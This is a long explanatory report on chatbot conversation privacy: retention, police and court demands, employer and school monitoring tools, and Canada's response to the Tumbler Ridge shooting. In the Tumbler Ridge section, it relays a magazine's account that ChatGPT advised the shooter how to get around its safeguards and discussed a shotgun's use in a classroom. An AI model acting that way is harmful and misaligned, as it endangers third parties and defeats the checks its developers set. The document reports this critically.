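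According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the conversations stay in storage that the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated tools look for patterns across related conversations, and if they find a risk, OpenAI receives a signal giving the category and severity but not the text. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share the conversation with OpenAI, for instance to appeal.

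About two weeks later, Anthropic announced a similar system. It worked on the design with more than 100 businesses, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, and flags go to the customer's staff, so nobody at Anthropic needs to review them. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention. On Amazon's cloud, this arrangement lasts until December 31, 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. For everyone else, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed a minimum retention period of 30 days in November.

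The choice of cloud company also affects who may read the data. On Amazon's service, AWS stores the retained conversations, handles any human review itself, and does not share the conversations with the model's developer. On Google's service, customers who want to use Fable 5 must agree to share the data with Anthropic.

Both new systems weaken the claim that the AI company itself has to hold the conversations, although someone still has to store them. They also leave individual users with less control than large customers. Anthropic accepts that human review of flags helps clear false positives, and a large bank can now give that job to its own trained staff. Ruth has no staff and no contract to negotiate, and the company that flagged her also keeps her conversations. Whether providers should store less about everyone is a design question discussed later.

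### Government demands

Police can request user data without waiting for a referral. OpenAI's government request policy (2026) follows the legal division described earlier, requiring a warrant for contents and at least a subpoena for other records. Officers must also identify the account unambiguously and state the period and the kinds of records they want.

Those requirements narrow a request, but it can still be broad. If a judge approved a warrant for a year of Ruth's chats, the police would get what she wrote about her health and her marriage as well as the threat. OpenAI says it provides only the data that the legal papers specify, so how much the police learn depends largely on how the warrant is written and what data the company still has.

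Under section 2703(f) of the Stored Communications Act, the police can also ask a provider to preserve records while they seek a warrant or other legal authority to obtain them. OpenAI will preserve a user's data for up to 90 days on a valid request, and for another 90 if the police ask again. If a request arrived a week after Ruth deleted her conversation, it could save a copy that OpenAI was about to erase, though OpenAI would not have to hand it over yet.

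An emergency request needs no warrant, but OpenAI wants officers to describe the danger, explain why there is no time for the usual legal process and show how the data would help prevent the harm. It decides case by case.

OpenAI's Irish company serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and it requires an order authorized by a judge before it gives data to Irish authorities. Authorities elsewhere generally have to go through diplomatic or other official channels. Both the Irish and the American company may answer a foreign demand directly if it is valid where it was issued and consistent with local law and international human rights norms.

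OpenAI promises to tell a user about a government demand before disclosing anything, unless the law forbids this. It may withhold notice in exceptional circumstances, such as an emergency in which notice could endanger someone. If a court has ordered secrecy, OpenAI tells the user once the order expires. For a preservation request, it says only that it "may" give notice. The promise does not mention reports that OpenAI makes on its own initiative. Ruth would therefore be more likely to learn that the police had asked for her conversation than that OpenAI had sent it to them on its own initiative.

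Counts of government requests could show how often this happens. Anthropic publishes counts every six months, covering requests for content, other records and emergency disclosure. In July 2026, the latest report it listed covered the second half of 2025, although its figures for banned accounts ran to the end of June 2026. These counts are hard to interpret because one request can cover many accounts, and a company that complies with nearly every request may be receiving well-founded warrants or failing to challenge weak ones.

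### Lawsuits and the New York Times order

A private lawsuit can block the deletion of far more people's chats than a police request can. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. The newspaper wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduced its articles, and argued that users who had gotten ChatGPT to do so might be deleting their chats. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI objected, but in June the district judge, Sidney Stein, let the order stand.

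Users who had nothing to do with the case could no longer erase their conversations. OpenAI told them that the order did not change whether it trained models on their chats, and that its normal rule was still to delete within 30 days unless legal or security reasons required otherwise. The order was one of those legal reasons. It did not affect API customers with zero retention, who had no stored conversations to preserve.

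OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025, but it kept the data it had already set aside. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the news organizations a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026. The combined suits by authors and news publishers were still pending in November 2026, according to the Authors Alliance.

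OpenAI was the defendant in that case, so the plaintiffs were seeking evidence from their opponent. If Ruth's supervisor sued her, OpenAI would not be a party to the lawsuit, and the Stored Communications Act could matter a great deal. The act has no exception for civil subpoenas, so someone who wants the contents of another person's email for a lawsuit generally has to demand them from that person rather than the email company. If the act covers chatbots, the supervisor would have to ask Ruth for her chats, and she could at least object before a court saw them.

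Whether the act covers chatbots is still unsettled. Pfefferkorn makes a strong argument that it does, but Cheon and colleagues chose not to rely on it or resolve the question. They used the act's emergency exception only as a comparison for judging company policies.

### Are chats with an AI privileged?

Privilege, a separate protection, lets a person withhold certain confidential communications from a court, such as those with a lawyer. A related rule, the work-product doctrine, protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Trial judges applied these rules to chatbots in early 2026 and reached different results.

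In *United States v. Heppner*, a man charged with fraud had used Claude to write documents about his possible defense and later gave them to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan ruled in February 2026 that prosecutors could use them. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose user data to the authorities, so the defendant could not reasonably expect confidentiality. The work-product doctrine did not protect the documents either, because the defendant's lawyers had not told him to prepare them.

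That same month, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan refused to order a woman representing herself to hand over her work with ChatGPT. She had prepared the material for her lawsuit, and the judge held that typing it into a chatbot was not the same as showing it to her opponent. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because Warner was doing the work of a lawyer she didn't have, whereas Heppner had lawyers and acted without them. Neither ruling binds other courts.

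A company may write a broad sharing clause into its privacy policy so that it can act in an emergency. Under Rakoff's reasoning, a court may then read that clause as a reason to treat every conversation on the service as less than confidential. Ruth would have little to claim in any case, since she was not seeking legal advice or preparing for a lawsuit when she wrote about her supervisor.

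## What employers and schools see

So far Ruth has used her own account. If she had typed the same words into an account that the furniture store provided, the store could read them without a subpoena, whether or not the AI company had flagged them.

### How a workplace account differs

An employer that buys ChatGPT for its staff controls the accounts. According to OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account*, an administrator may be able to read, export, keep or delete a worker's prompts, files and replies, and can choose to share them with OpenAI to improve its models. While someone is signed in to a managed account, the employer's contract with OpenAI applies instead of OpenAI's consumer terms and privacy policy. A worker who wants to read that contract has to ask the administrator for a copy. OpenAI says that members on the Business plan do not automatically see one another's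 chats.

A worker's personal account stays separate from the work account even if the worker switches between them in one browser. But if Ruth had opened her own account with her work email address, the store could later claim that address's domain, and its administrator might then gain access to the account's data. OpenAI also reserves the right to enforce its rules across accounts that a user has linked for switching, so someone who breaks the rules at work could lose a personal account.

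OpenAI has become more explicit about this access. On May 28, 2026, it removed a sentence saying that "only end users can view their conversations" and wrote that administrators can view, export and delete them, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that archives companies' terms. For Enterprise customers, only the wording may have changed, because the Mozilla Foundation had already quoted an earlier text saying that Enterprise administrators could get a log of conversations through a compliance interface.

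### What the monitoring tools show

A compliance interface lets an employer's software collect records from the AI company automatically. ChatGPT Enterprise's interface, which also serves schools and universities on the Edu plan, includes the text of conversations. Only the workspace owner can grant permission to collect that text, according to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*. The logs last 30 days, but an employer can download them continuously and keep its copies for as long as its policies allow. Employers can connect the logs to software that searches for evidence in lawsuits, prevents leaks of confidential data or raises security alerts.

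A worker can do little to keep a chat out of these logs. ChatGPT lets users lock a chat with a PIN, but the employer still receives the messages. Deleted chats stay available to the employer for up to 30 days after they disappear from the worker's screen, according to *ChatGPT Enterprise Deployment Documentation*, a guide from Cyberhaven, a security company whose product reads the logs.

Claude Enterprise keeps activity records separate from the content of chats. An activity log records who signed in, started a chat or uploaded a file, and when, but not the prompts or replies. The log goes back six years at most, and no further than the day the employer turned it on, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*. To read prompts and replies, the employer needs a key with a separate permission. Anthropic keeps the chats indefinitely unless the employer sets a limit or the worker deletes them.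 Only one person, the organization's Primary Owner, can turn on the Compliance API, according to Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API*.

If a worker deletes a Claude chat, the employer can still see that it existed and when the worker deleted it, but can no longer retrieve the text. Deleting a chat she regretted would therefore protect Ruth more in Claude than in ChatGPT, provided she did it before the store's software copied the chat. The interface also returns transcripts of work done with Claude in Excel, Word, Outlook and the Chrome browser, among other programs. Anthropic's *Compliance API* also describes "inference hooks", which send each prompt they cover to the employer's own security server, where software can block it before the model answers.

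Microsoft sells a monitoring product, Purview Communication Compliance, that lets employers flag their staff's conversations with its Copilot chatbot. The employer writes a policy using keywords, classifiers or types of sensitive information, and names the people who will review the matches. When a prompt or reply matches, its full text appears in a review queue. Reviewers can tag it, escalate it, download it or mark it resolved. By default, the product replaces usernames with pseudonyms, and it logs what reviewers do. But Microsoft also explains how to set the share of conversations under review to 100%, with no conditions, so that an employer can learn how its staff use AI.

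For an extra charge, Purview can use browser and network activity to detect what workers type into outside AI services. If the store paid for this, Ruth could trigger an alert at work by using her personal account on a store computer, even though the store doesn't control that account.

Whether workers know about any of this depends mostly on their employer. When users set up a managed account, OpenAI notifies them of what an administrator may be able to do, but Ruth could not learn from that notice whether the store collects her chats, who reads them or which words cause a flag. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI's terms make the employer responsible for getting any worker consent the law requires. Anthropic's and Microsoft's guides do not mention any message to the worker when someone opens a chat.

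### From an alert to discipline

Suppose the store gives Ruth access to Copilot and has a Purview policy for threatening language. Her threat enters the queue, and a reviewer on the security or compliance team opens it. The pseudonym hides her name, but the message mentions her supervisor, her cut hours and the time he locks up, so anyone who knew the store could guess who wrote it. Purview creates an entry for each prompt or reply that matches the policy. Her request for help with a letter of complaint doesn't match, so the reviewer might judge the threat without seeing that request.

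If the reviewer escalates the case, it would normally go to the personnel department and to Ruth's manager, the man she threatened. He has a strong claim to know about a threat to his life, but he also has an interest in the outcome, and if he reads the whole chat he will find a draft complaint against himself. The store could warn him, tell him what he needs to know to stay safe, and have someone else decide what happens to Ruth. The software doesn't require the store to do this, or require the personnel department to hear Ruth's side before suspending or dismissing her.

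The store may also have more freedom than OpenAI to call the police. The Stored Communications Act's limits on disclosure generally don't cover an employer that runs accounts only for its own staff, so the store could probably give officers its exported copy of the chat even when there is no emergency. OpenAI may still scan the same conversation under its own rules, so one message can lead to two separate investigations.

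Employers can also flag conversations about far more than violence. They could set a keyword policy to match "resign", "lawyer" or "union" as easily as "kill". If a worker uses the company's chatbot to prepare a grievance, the company may be able to read the drafts.

### Dismissals over AI chats

Rulings on such dismissals are still rare. In September 2026, Illingworth wrote in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* that no employer had yet been shown to have disciplined a worker for the contents of chats in an enterprise AI tool.

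A Dutch case came close two months later. A consultant on sick leave had used ChatGPT on a work laptop to discuss negotiating his severance. His employer checked the laptop, found the chats and fired him immediately. IBTimes UK's *Boss Checks Sick Worker's Laptop, Finds $55,000 ChatGPT Severance Chats* (2026) reports that the court considered his use of the laptop blameworthy but not serious enough for immediate dismissal. The court awarded him £6,517.42, a small fraction of the $55,000 in the headline. Illingworth's observation may still hold, because the employer found the chats on a device rather than through a compliance interface.

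In Beijing, a woman surnamed Wu worked in an insurance company's legal department. In July 2024, on a manager's recommendation, she used an outside AI platform to help with slides and data analysis, uploading a table of audit findings that she had reworked. The company fired her a month later, arguing that the platform kept users' data and might leak it. Yangtse Evening Post's *员工使用AI辅助办公遭辞退，法院判了！* (2026) reports that the Chaoyang District court found the dismissal unlawful. The company's rules required intent, and Wu had none. The company had never banned outside AI tools or trained staff about them, and it could not prove that anything had leaked. The court gave Wu her job back, with lost wages and bonuses.

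The court's treatment of risk matters for flags generally. The insurer relied on what the platform might do with the data, but the court wanted evidence of a breach or actual harm. A classifier score is likewise a reason to investigate, and an employer that fires someone on the score alone does so without finding out what happened.

Both workers won, but these cases are a poor guide to how such disputes usually end, because there is no ruling when a worker resigns quietly, accepts a settlement, or has no legal claim under their country's law.

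### Europe's limits on monitoring

The leading European case predates chatbots. Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian sales engineer, used a work Yahoo Messenger account to write to his fiancée and his brother. His employer, which banned personal use, read the messages and fired him. Romanian courts upheld the dismissal. The European Court of Human Rights' *Grand Chamber judgment in the case of Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) held that those courts had failed to protect his private life and correspondence under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It found that they had not even determined whether the employer had warned him that it might monitor his messages.

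National courts now have to weigh several factors, set out in summaries by Ropes & Gray's *The European Court of Human Rights sets out criteria for lawful monitoring* (2017) and Mondaq:

- whether the employer told the worker beforehand that it might monitor communications, and that it was doing so;
- how far the monitoring went and how deeply it intruded;
- whether the employer had a legitimate reason for it;
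- whether a less intrusive method than reading the contents would have worked;
- what happened to the worker, and how the employer used the results;
- whether the worker had adequate safeguards.

The Convention, like the US Constitution, binds governments, so Bărbulescu won his case against Romania rather than his employer. But the European court holds that governments must also protect people from private employers, so a national court can violate the Convention by upholding a dismissal without this analysis.

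Applying the factors to AI chats would make some of Purview's settings hard to defend. An employer that reads every conversation to learn how its staff use AI would struggle to show that counting or sampling conversations was not enough. A policy that flags only threats and has a small group of reviewers would be much easier to defend. OpenAI's notice at account setup would help an employer but probably wouldn't be enough alone, because it covers what administrators can do rather than what that employer does.

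In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds more detailed duties. An employer needs a legal basis for monitoring, and consent is usually a weak one because workers can't easily refuse their boss. Most employers therefore rely on a legitimate interest, which they must balance against the worker's interests. They have to tell workers what data they collect, why, and how long they keep it, and workers can ask for a copy. Employers must often assess the risks of systematic monitoring in writing before it starts.

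These duties can decide a dismissal case. In July 2026 a court in The Hague set aside the firing of an employee whose employer had secretly analyzed login and logout times. According to Law & More's *Login monitoring and summary dismissal*, the employer had no adequate legal basis and could have used less intrusive means. The court added that being off the network does not prove someone wasn't working. Chats reveal much more than login times, so an employer that secretly read them would probably have an even weaker case.

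Under section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer also needs the agreement of the works council, which employees elect, before introducing technology to monitor their behavior or performance. German courts apply the rule to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so it would very likely cover a ChatGPT workspace with exportable logs. If the employer and the council cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. A council can use the agreement requirement to bargain over who may open a chat and whether managers may use a flag in disciplinary proceedings.

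None of this applies in a workplace without a council. Where there is one, the right still depends on what the employer can see. In January 2024 a Hamburg labor court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts, reasoning that the employer had no access to what staff typed.

### Notice laws and at-will jobs in the United States

A few American states require employers to disclose monitoring. Since May 2022, New York has required private employers that monitor email, calls or internet use to give new employees written notice. Employees must acknowledge the notice, and employers must also post it where staff can see it. The state attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $500 for a first violation, $1,000 for a second and $3,000 for each later one. Connecticut and Delaware have similar statutes, but Connecticut's lets an employer skip the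 notice if it has reasonable grounds to believe that an employee is breaking the law and that monitoring may produce evidence. That exception could well apply to Ruth's threat.

These laws require the first Bărbulescu factor, advance notice, and little else. Once Ruth acknowledges a sentence about electronic monitoring on her first day, a New York employer can read every chat in her work account without giving a reason, and it does not have to explain itself to her if it acts on what it reads.

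Most other states don't require even that. Federal wiretap law allows monitoring with a worker's consent, which employers commonly obtain through a policy that staff must accept, and the Stored Communications Act exempts access authorized by whoever provides the service. In *Bourke v. Nissan* (1993), a California appeals court found that two employees had no reasonable expectation of privacy in personal messages on the company's email system. Most American workers also have at-will jobs, so their employers can dismiss them for almost any reason or none. Proof that the flag was mistaken would be of little use to Ruth, since the store could dismiss her anyway.

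Federal labor law bars most private employers from spying on workers who organize or act together over pay and conditions. That might protect a chat in which Ruth planned a joint complaint with her coworkers, but perhaps not her letter about her own hours.

### Schools

Thousands of American school districts use software such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to scan what pupils write on school accounts and devices, which can include conversations with chatbots. In September 2025 a 13-year-old boy in DeLand, Florida, used a school device to ask ChatGPT how to kill a friend in the middle of class. Gaggle's software alerted the officer stationed at the school, and police arrested the boy. He told them he was only trolling a friend who had annoyed him, according to the Volusia County Sheriff's Office. Because the alert came from the school's software, the arrest didn't depend on whether OpenAI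 had noticed the question or how its reviewers would have judged it.

An alert can lead to an arrest within hours. *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, an Associated Press investigation (Lurye, 2025), describes a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whose friends had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote in a chat tied to her school email that "we kill all the Mexico's". Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her before the morning was over. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and her parents could not speak to her until the next day. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

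Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used the product as intended and that he wished the adults had treated the joke as a teachable moment. But a 2023 Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence against a school to the police immediately. Such a rule leaves staff little room to consider context that a human reviewer would otherwise be there to notice, such as the teasing that came before the message.

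Schools sometimes release better data on false alarms than AI companies do, because schools are subject to public records laws. The Associated Press obtained records from Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle had alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues. More than 200, about one in six, were false alarms caused by homework. One student set off a flag by editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

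Officials in Lawrence thought a little over one-third of Gaggle's alerts were worth attention. That share would include a sad poem that led to a useful talk as well as a plan to hurt someone, and it doesn't account for any danger the software missed. Officials defend the system by saying it has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and one board member called the lost privacy a trade "for the greater good".

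In one Lawrence photography class, the principal's office called in students because Gaggle had flagged their pictures as nudity. The software had already deleted the pictures from their school accounts, which removed the evidence they needed to contest the accusation. They could show that the flag was wrong only because some of them had kept copies on their own devices. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

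In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 students in one year, about a tenth of the district, according to The Seattle Times and The Associated Press' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. At the district's arts school the share was about one in four, perhaps because students there write more fiction. A counselor at another school welcomed even the milder alerts as a chance to meet students she didn't know. But an alert can also get a student called to the principal's office over a short story.

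Lurye found that the school district's safety program in Polk County, Florida, received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, and that these led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations under a state law on mental health emergencies, or about one for every seven alerts. Some of those children may have been in serious danger, but we can't tell from the total how many were, or whether a counselor could have helped them without force.

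Collecting alerts also leaves a school holding sensitive material that it may not protect. When reporters asked the Vancouver district for records, the district inadvertently gave them access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents. The Seattle Times and The Associated Press' *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance* notes that the files had no password, so anyone with the link could read them.

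Unlike a private employer, a public school is part of the government, so the Constitution binds it. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a school must tell a student what it accuses them of before suspending them, even briefly. If the student denies it, the school must explain its evidence and let them respond. The school can remove a student who poses a continuing danger before the hearing, but must hold the hearing as soon as practicable. A 13-year-old suspended over a chatbot query therefore has a right to be heard that Ruth lacks at her store.

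Whether a school may scan everyone is less settled. In August 2025, a group of current and former Lawrence students sued their district in federal court. Their complaint, as quoted by the Lawrence Journal-World, alleges "drag-net searches and seizures" of all students' expression "without any suspicion" of wrongdoing. Since *New Jersey v. T.L.O.* (1985), a school official searching a student's belongings has generally needed reasonable grounds to suspect that student. A district that scans everyone's files has no such grounds for most students. It can reply that it owns the accounts and that students know this. American employers have won with much the same argument for decades. But unlike employees, who can look for another job, students usually have to attend school and often have to use its software for homework.

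## The case for reporting dangerous users sooner

An AI company may learn of a threat that no employer, school or relative has seen. If an employee reads the threat and finds it credible, nobody outside the company can act on it unless the company reports it. People who want earlier reporting argue that this knowledge creates a duty to warn those who can prevent the violence. They say the company need not be sure that an attack is coming, because the police can investigate further.

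A ban doesn't meet this duty. It stops the user from misusing the product but doesn't protect the people the user may hurt, and the company may no longer be able to monitor someone it had reason to worry about. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI banned the user but didn't alert anyone.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT conversations of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia. Owen and Hayes (2026) write in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a memo to two Canadian ministers, that the systems flagged them several times and that employees debated whether to tell the police. The company's leaders decided that the conversations did not meet its threshold, and OpenAI did not contact the authorities. It closed the account for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it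 would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*.

On February 10, 2026, eight months after the ban, Van Rootselaar killed eight people, including five pupils at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, and then herself. Once her name was public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. OpenAI then gave that account to the police.

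The Wall Street Journal revealed the June decision later that month. OpenAI said "over-enforcement" could harm young people, for instance if officers arrived unannounced at their door. Owen and Hayes grant that this worry is not entirely unreasonable, but object that the company alone weighed it, when no Canadian regulator knew its rules or had the power to examine them.

Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa on February 24. The ministers left disappointed, and the justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened new legislation unless the company changed its approach quickly. OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), replied by letter two days later. She confirmed that human reviewers had considered a referral in June and had not found "credible and imminent planning". She wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would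 refer the June account if the company discovered it today. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems.

The letter supports earlier reporting, since OpenAI conceded that its old threshold had been too high for this case. But OpenAI made that concession after it knew how the case had ended, and warning signs look clearer in hindsight. Only OpenAI has the records to run a fairer test, which would apply the old and new criteria to every violent conversation flagged in June 2025 and compare how many harmless people would have been reported to the police under each.

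O'Leary wrote that work on the new criteria had begun "several months ago", which suggests that it started before the attack. Applying the new criteria to old cases would require reviewing those cases again. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported on March 5 that Solomon had asked OpenAI to reconsider every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether to refer it to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told him that reassessments were already underway. Solomon also asked experts from the Canadian AI Safety Institute to assess the company's new protocols. OpenAI apologized in April.

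A review like this is possible only if the company still has the conversations, so people who favor earlier reporting have a reason to favor longer retention too. Unlike a newly flagged user, someone who wrote a threat eleven months ago may have since recovered, moved or forgotten writing it, and a police visit could harm them without making anyone safer.

### What is established and what is alleged

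OpenAI has confirmed the detection, the human review, the ban, the decision not to call the police and the second account. The account of the staff debate comes from press reports. Much less is certain about what Van Rootselaar and ChatGPT wrote to each other. OpenAI had not shared those conversations with the public or the Canadian government when O'Leary sent her letter.

In September 2026 the American magazine Mother Jones published what it said were parts of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations, without disclosing its sources. According to The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026), the magazine reported that OpenAI closed her first account after she sought advice about mass-killing scenarios at a famous real mall. On her second account, ChatGPT reportedly advised her how to get around its safeguards and discussed how effective a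 shotgun would be in a classroom. OpenAI did not respond to The Canadian Press' requests for comment. The RCMP would not say whether it had seen the chats, but said every company it had asked for information had complied. OpenAI has since lost a bid to keep the logs secret, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*, so it may become possible to check the magazine's account.

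The government of British Columbia, survivors and witnesses are suing OpenAI and Altman. Their claims about the company's responsibility for the attack are allegations.

If the magazine's account is accurate, it strengthens the case for a referral in June, because Van Rootselaar had named a target. But she attacked a different place, so warning the mall would have protected nobody in Tumbler Ridge. A referral could have helped only if the police had gone to see her. Looser criteria also have limits. The classroom conversation reportedly took place on an account that OpenAI did not connect to her until after the attack, so reviewers could not have assessed it as the work of a banned user under any referral criteria.

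### How sure a company should be

The argument for acting on weaker signs compares two mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that a user will attack someone if nobody intervenes, and *e* the chance that a referral would prevent the attack. Let *L* be the harm of an attack and *H* the harm of sending the police to someone harmless. On this simple account, the company should refer the user when

*p* × *e* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *H*.

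Suppose, for illustration, that an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken referral and that a referral prevents one attack in five. The company should then refer anyone whose chance of attacking is above roughly 0.5%. A small chance can justify acting when many lives are at stake, even though few people would call 0.5% a credible threat. For the same reason, people who hold this view resist requiring that a threat be imminent.

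But by the same numbers, at the cutoff the company would report about 200 harmless people for every person who would have attacked, and about 1,000 for every attack it prevented. If a referral prevented only one attack in fifty, the cutoff would rise to nearly 5%. The calculation also depends on reviewers being able to estimate such probabilities. A reviewer reading Ruth's messages would have to decide whether people who write such things kill someone once in 100 cases or once in 1,000, and could not determine that from the conversation.

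Reporting early can also allow a gentler response. Weeks before a possible attack, a mental health team might visit, or relatives might lock up a gun. When an attack seems hours away, the police are more likely to send armed officers. But the company can't choose the response, and officers who receive a vague early report may still treat it as an emergency.

### What Canada's Bill C-34 would require

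On June 10, 2026, the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. It would regulate social media and chatbot services and create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce the rules. As introduced, the bill places no general duty on chatbot companies to report dangerous users to the police.

Section 51 of Bill C-34, quoted in Freezenet's *An Analysis of Bill C-34*, would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm or to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. The chatbot would also have to direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available at that moment. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) says this requirement is almost certainly a direct response to Tumbler Ridge.

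The rule would cover Ruth's threat. ChatGPT would stop and offer her a person to talk to, and section 51 would not require the company to tell her supervisor or the police. The rule might not cover someone who asks about violence as a hypothetical, as Van Rootselaar reportedly did, because such a user may not have expressed any intention.

The bill's police provisions mainly require disclosure. Social media companies would have to describe the criteria and processes, "if any", that they use to decide whether to notify the RCMP or another police force. They would also have to tell the Commission how many notifications they made, which agencies they notified and in what circumstances, though the public version of the plan would omit the circumstances. The disclosure rules for chatbot companies appear to be copied from the social media ones, according to Freezenet.

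The words "if any" mean that a company could comply by stating that it has no criteria. The disclosure rule also covers more cases than OpenAI's threshold, because it applies to content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk of death or serious bodily harm and does not mention imminence. A company would have to explain how it handles such cases but could still decline to refer most of them.

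A firmer duty could come later, because section 52 would let the government add measures for emergencies by regulation. GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms* notes that the Commission could also issue guidance on when services should communicate with the police. Members of Parliament are therefore voting on a framework whose most important rule on referrals may not exist yet. Geist (2026) similarly complains in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* that the bill as a whole leaves dozens of key issues to future regulations.

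The Epoch Times opinion piece *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that companies facing unclear duties and large fines will monitor more conversations and give more of them to the police. The Commission could impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of a company's global revenue, whichever is greater. The prediction about monitoring is convincing. The table of contents of *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) lists a section headed "Proactive search of content not required", but a chatbot can't interrupt a user who threatens to kill someone unless software is checking what users write. The prediction about the police is weaker, because the bill's quoted sections don't require companies to call them. Companies might still over-report to avoid the criticism OpenAI received.

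By December 5, 2026, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to take up amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass. Even then, getting the regulator working would take 12 to 18 months or more by the government's own estimate, according to an opposition member quoted by Geist. In September, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the fall, but in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, Karadeglija (2026) found it unclear whether he meant this bill or another.

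Owen and Hayes wanted an online safety law to cover chatbots, but had warned against centering it on police reports. They argue that mandatory reporting would require companies to monitor and disclose private conversations on a scale that fits poorly with Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, and that it would take effect only at the last moment, when safer design might have prevented the danger earlier. They prefer a regulator that examines each company's thresholds and risk assessments before anything goes wrong. Bill C-34 is closer to their proposal than to Fraser's threat.

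### British Columbia's request

After reading the Mother Jones article, British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code. She wants a "clearer pathway" for holding companies and individuals accountable for the actions of AI. Michael Shapray, a Vancouver lawyer, suggested that a reform could cover recklessness, or willful blindness to the possibility of a program counseling a crime.

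Her request concerns the help a chatbot gives, which is separate from the company's silence afterward. A company could report a user promptly and still face charges over what its model had told that user. The threat of prosecution could even discourage reporting, since the company's lawyers would have a reason to hesitate before sending police a transcript that might be used against it. A criminal law of this kind might therefore need to protect companies that report quickly, at least from having the report itself count against them.

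### Europe's existing duty and American law

The European Union already has a reporting duty, though it may not cover chatbots. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, applies when a hosting service learns of information that raises a suspicion that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is underway or is likely to happen. The service must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. If it can't tell which country is concerned, it must inform the authorities where it is based, Europol, or both.

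This threshold is much lower than OpenAI's. Article 18 requires only a suspicion and does not mention imminence, so a reviewer who believed Ruth might carry out her threat would probably have to report her, while one who read it as an outburst might have no suspicion to report. The act does not require companies to monitor everything their users write, so the duty depends on what a company knows.

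Article 18 applies to ChatGPT or Claude only if they count as hosting, which means storing information provided by a user at that user's request. A saved chat history seems to fit, at least for the user's own messages. A company could argue that its service mainly generates answers and stores messages only as a side effect, and that the user did not provide the model's half of the conversation. Lawmakers wrote the definition before ChatGPT existed. It is probably better read as covering saved messages, since people rely on the service to keep them, but temporary chats are a harder case. If that reading is right, chatbot companies have owed Europeans a stricter duty than the one Canada is still debating.

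In the United States, the emergency exception allows but does not require a provider to report a threat. State laws on chatbots have mostly dealt with the conversation itself. Owen and Hayes point to a California law that requires companies to have safety protocols and crisis referrals, and to a Texas ban on AI systems that encourage self-harm or violence. Neither law requires a company to report a threatening user to the police. The main American model for such a duty comes from a court case about a therapist.

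### The therapist's duty to protect

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar, and they did so briefly but released him because he seemed rational. The psychologist's superior ordered staff to take no further steps to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

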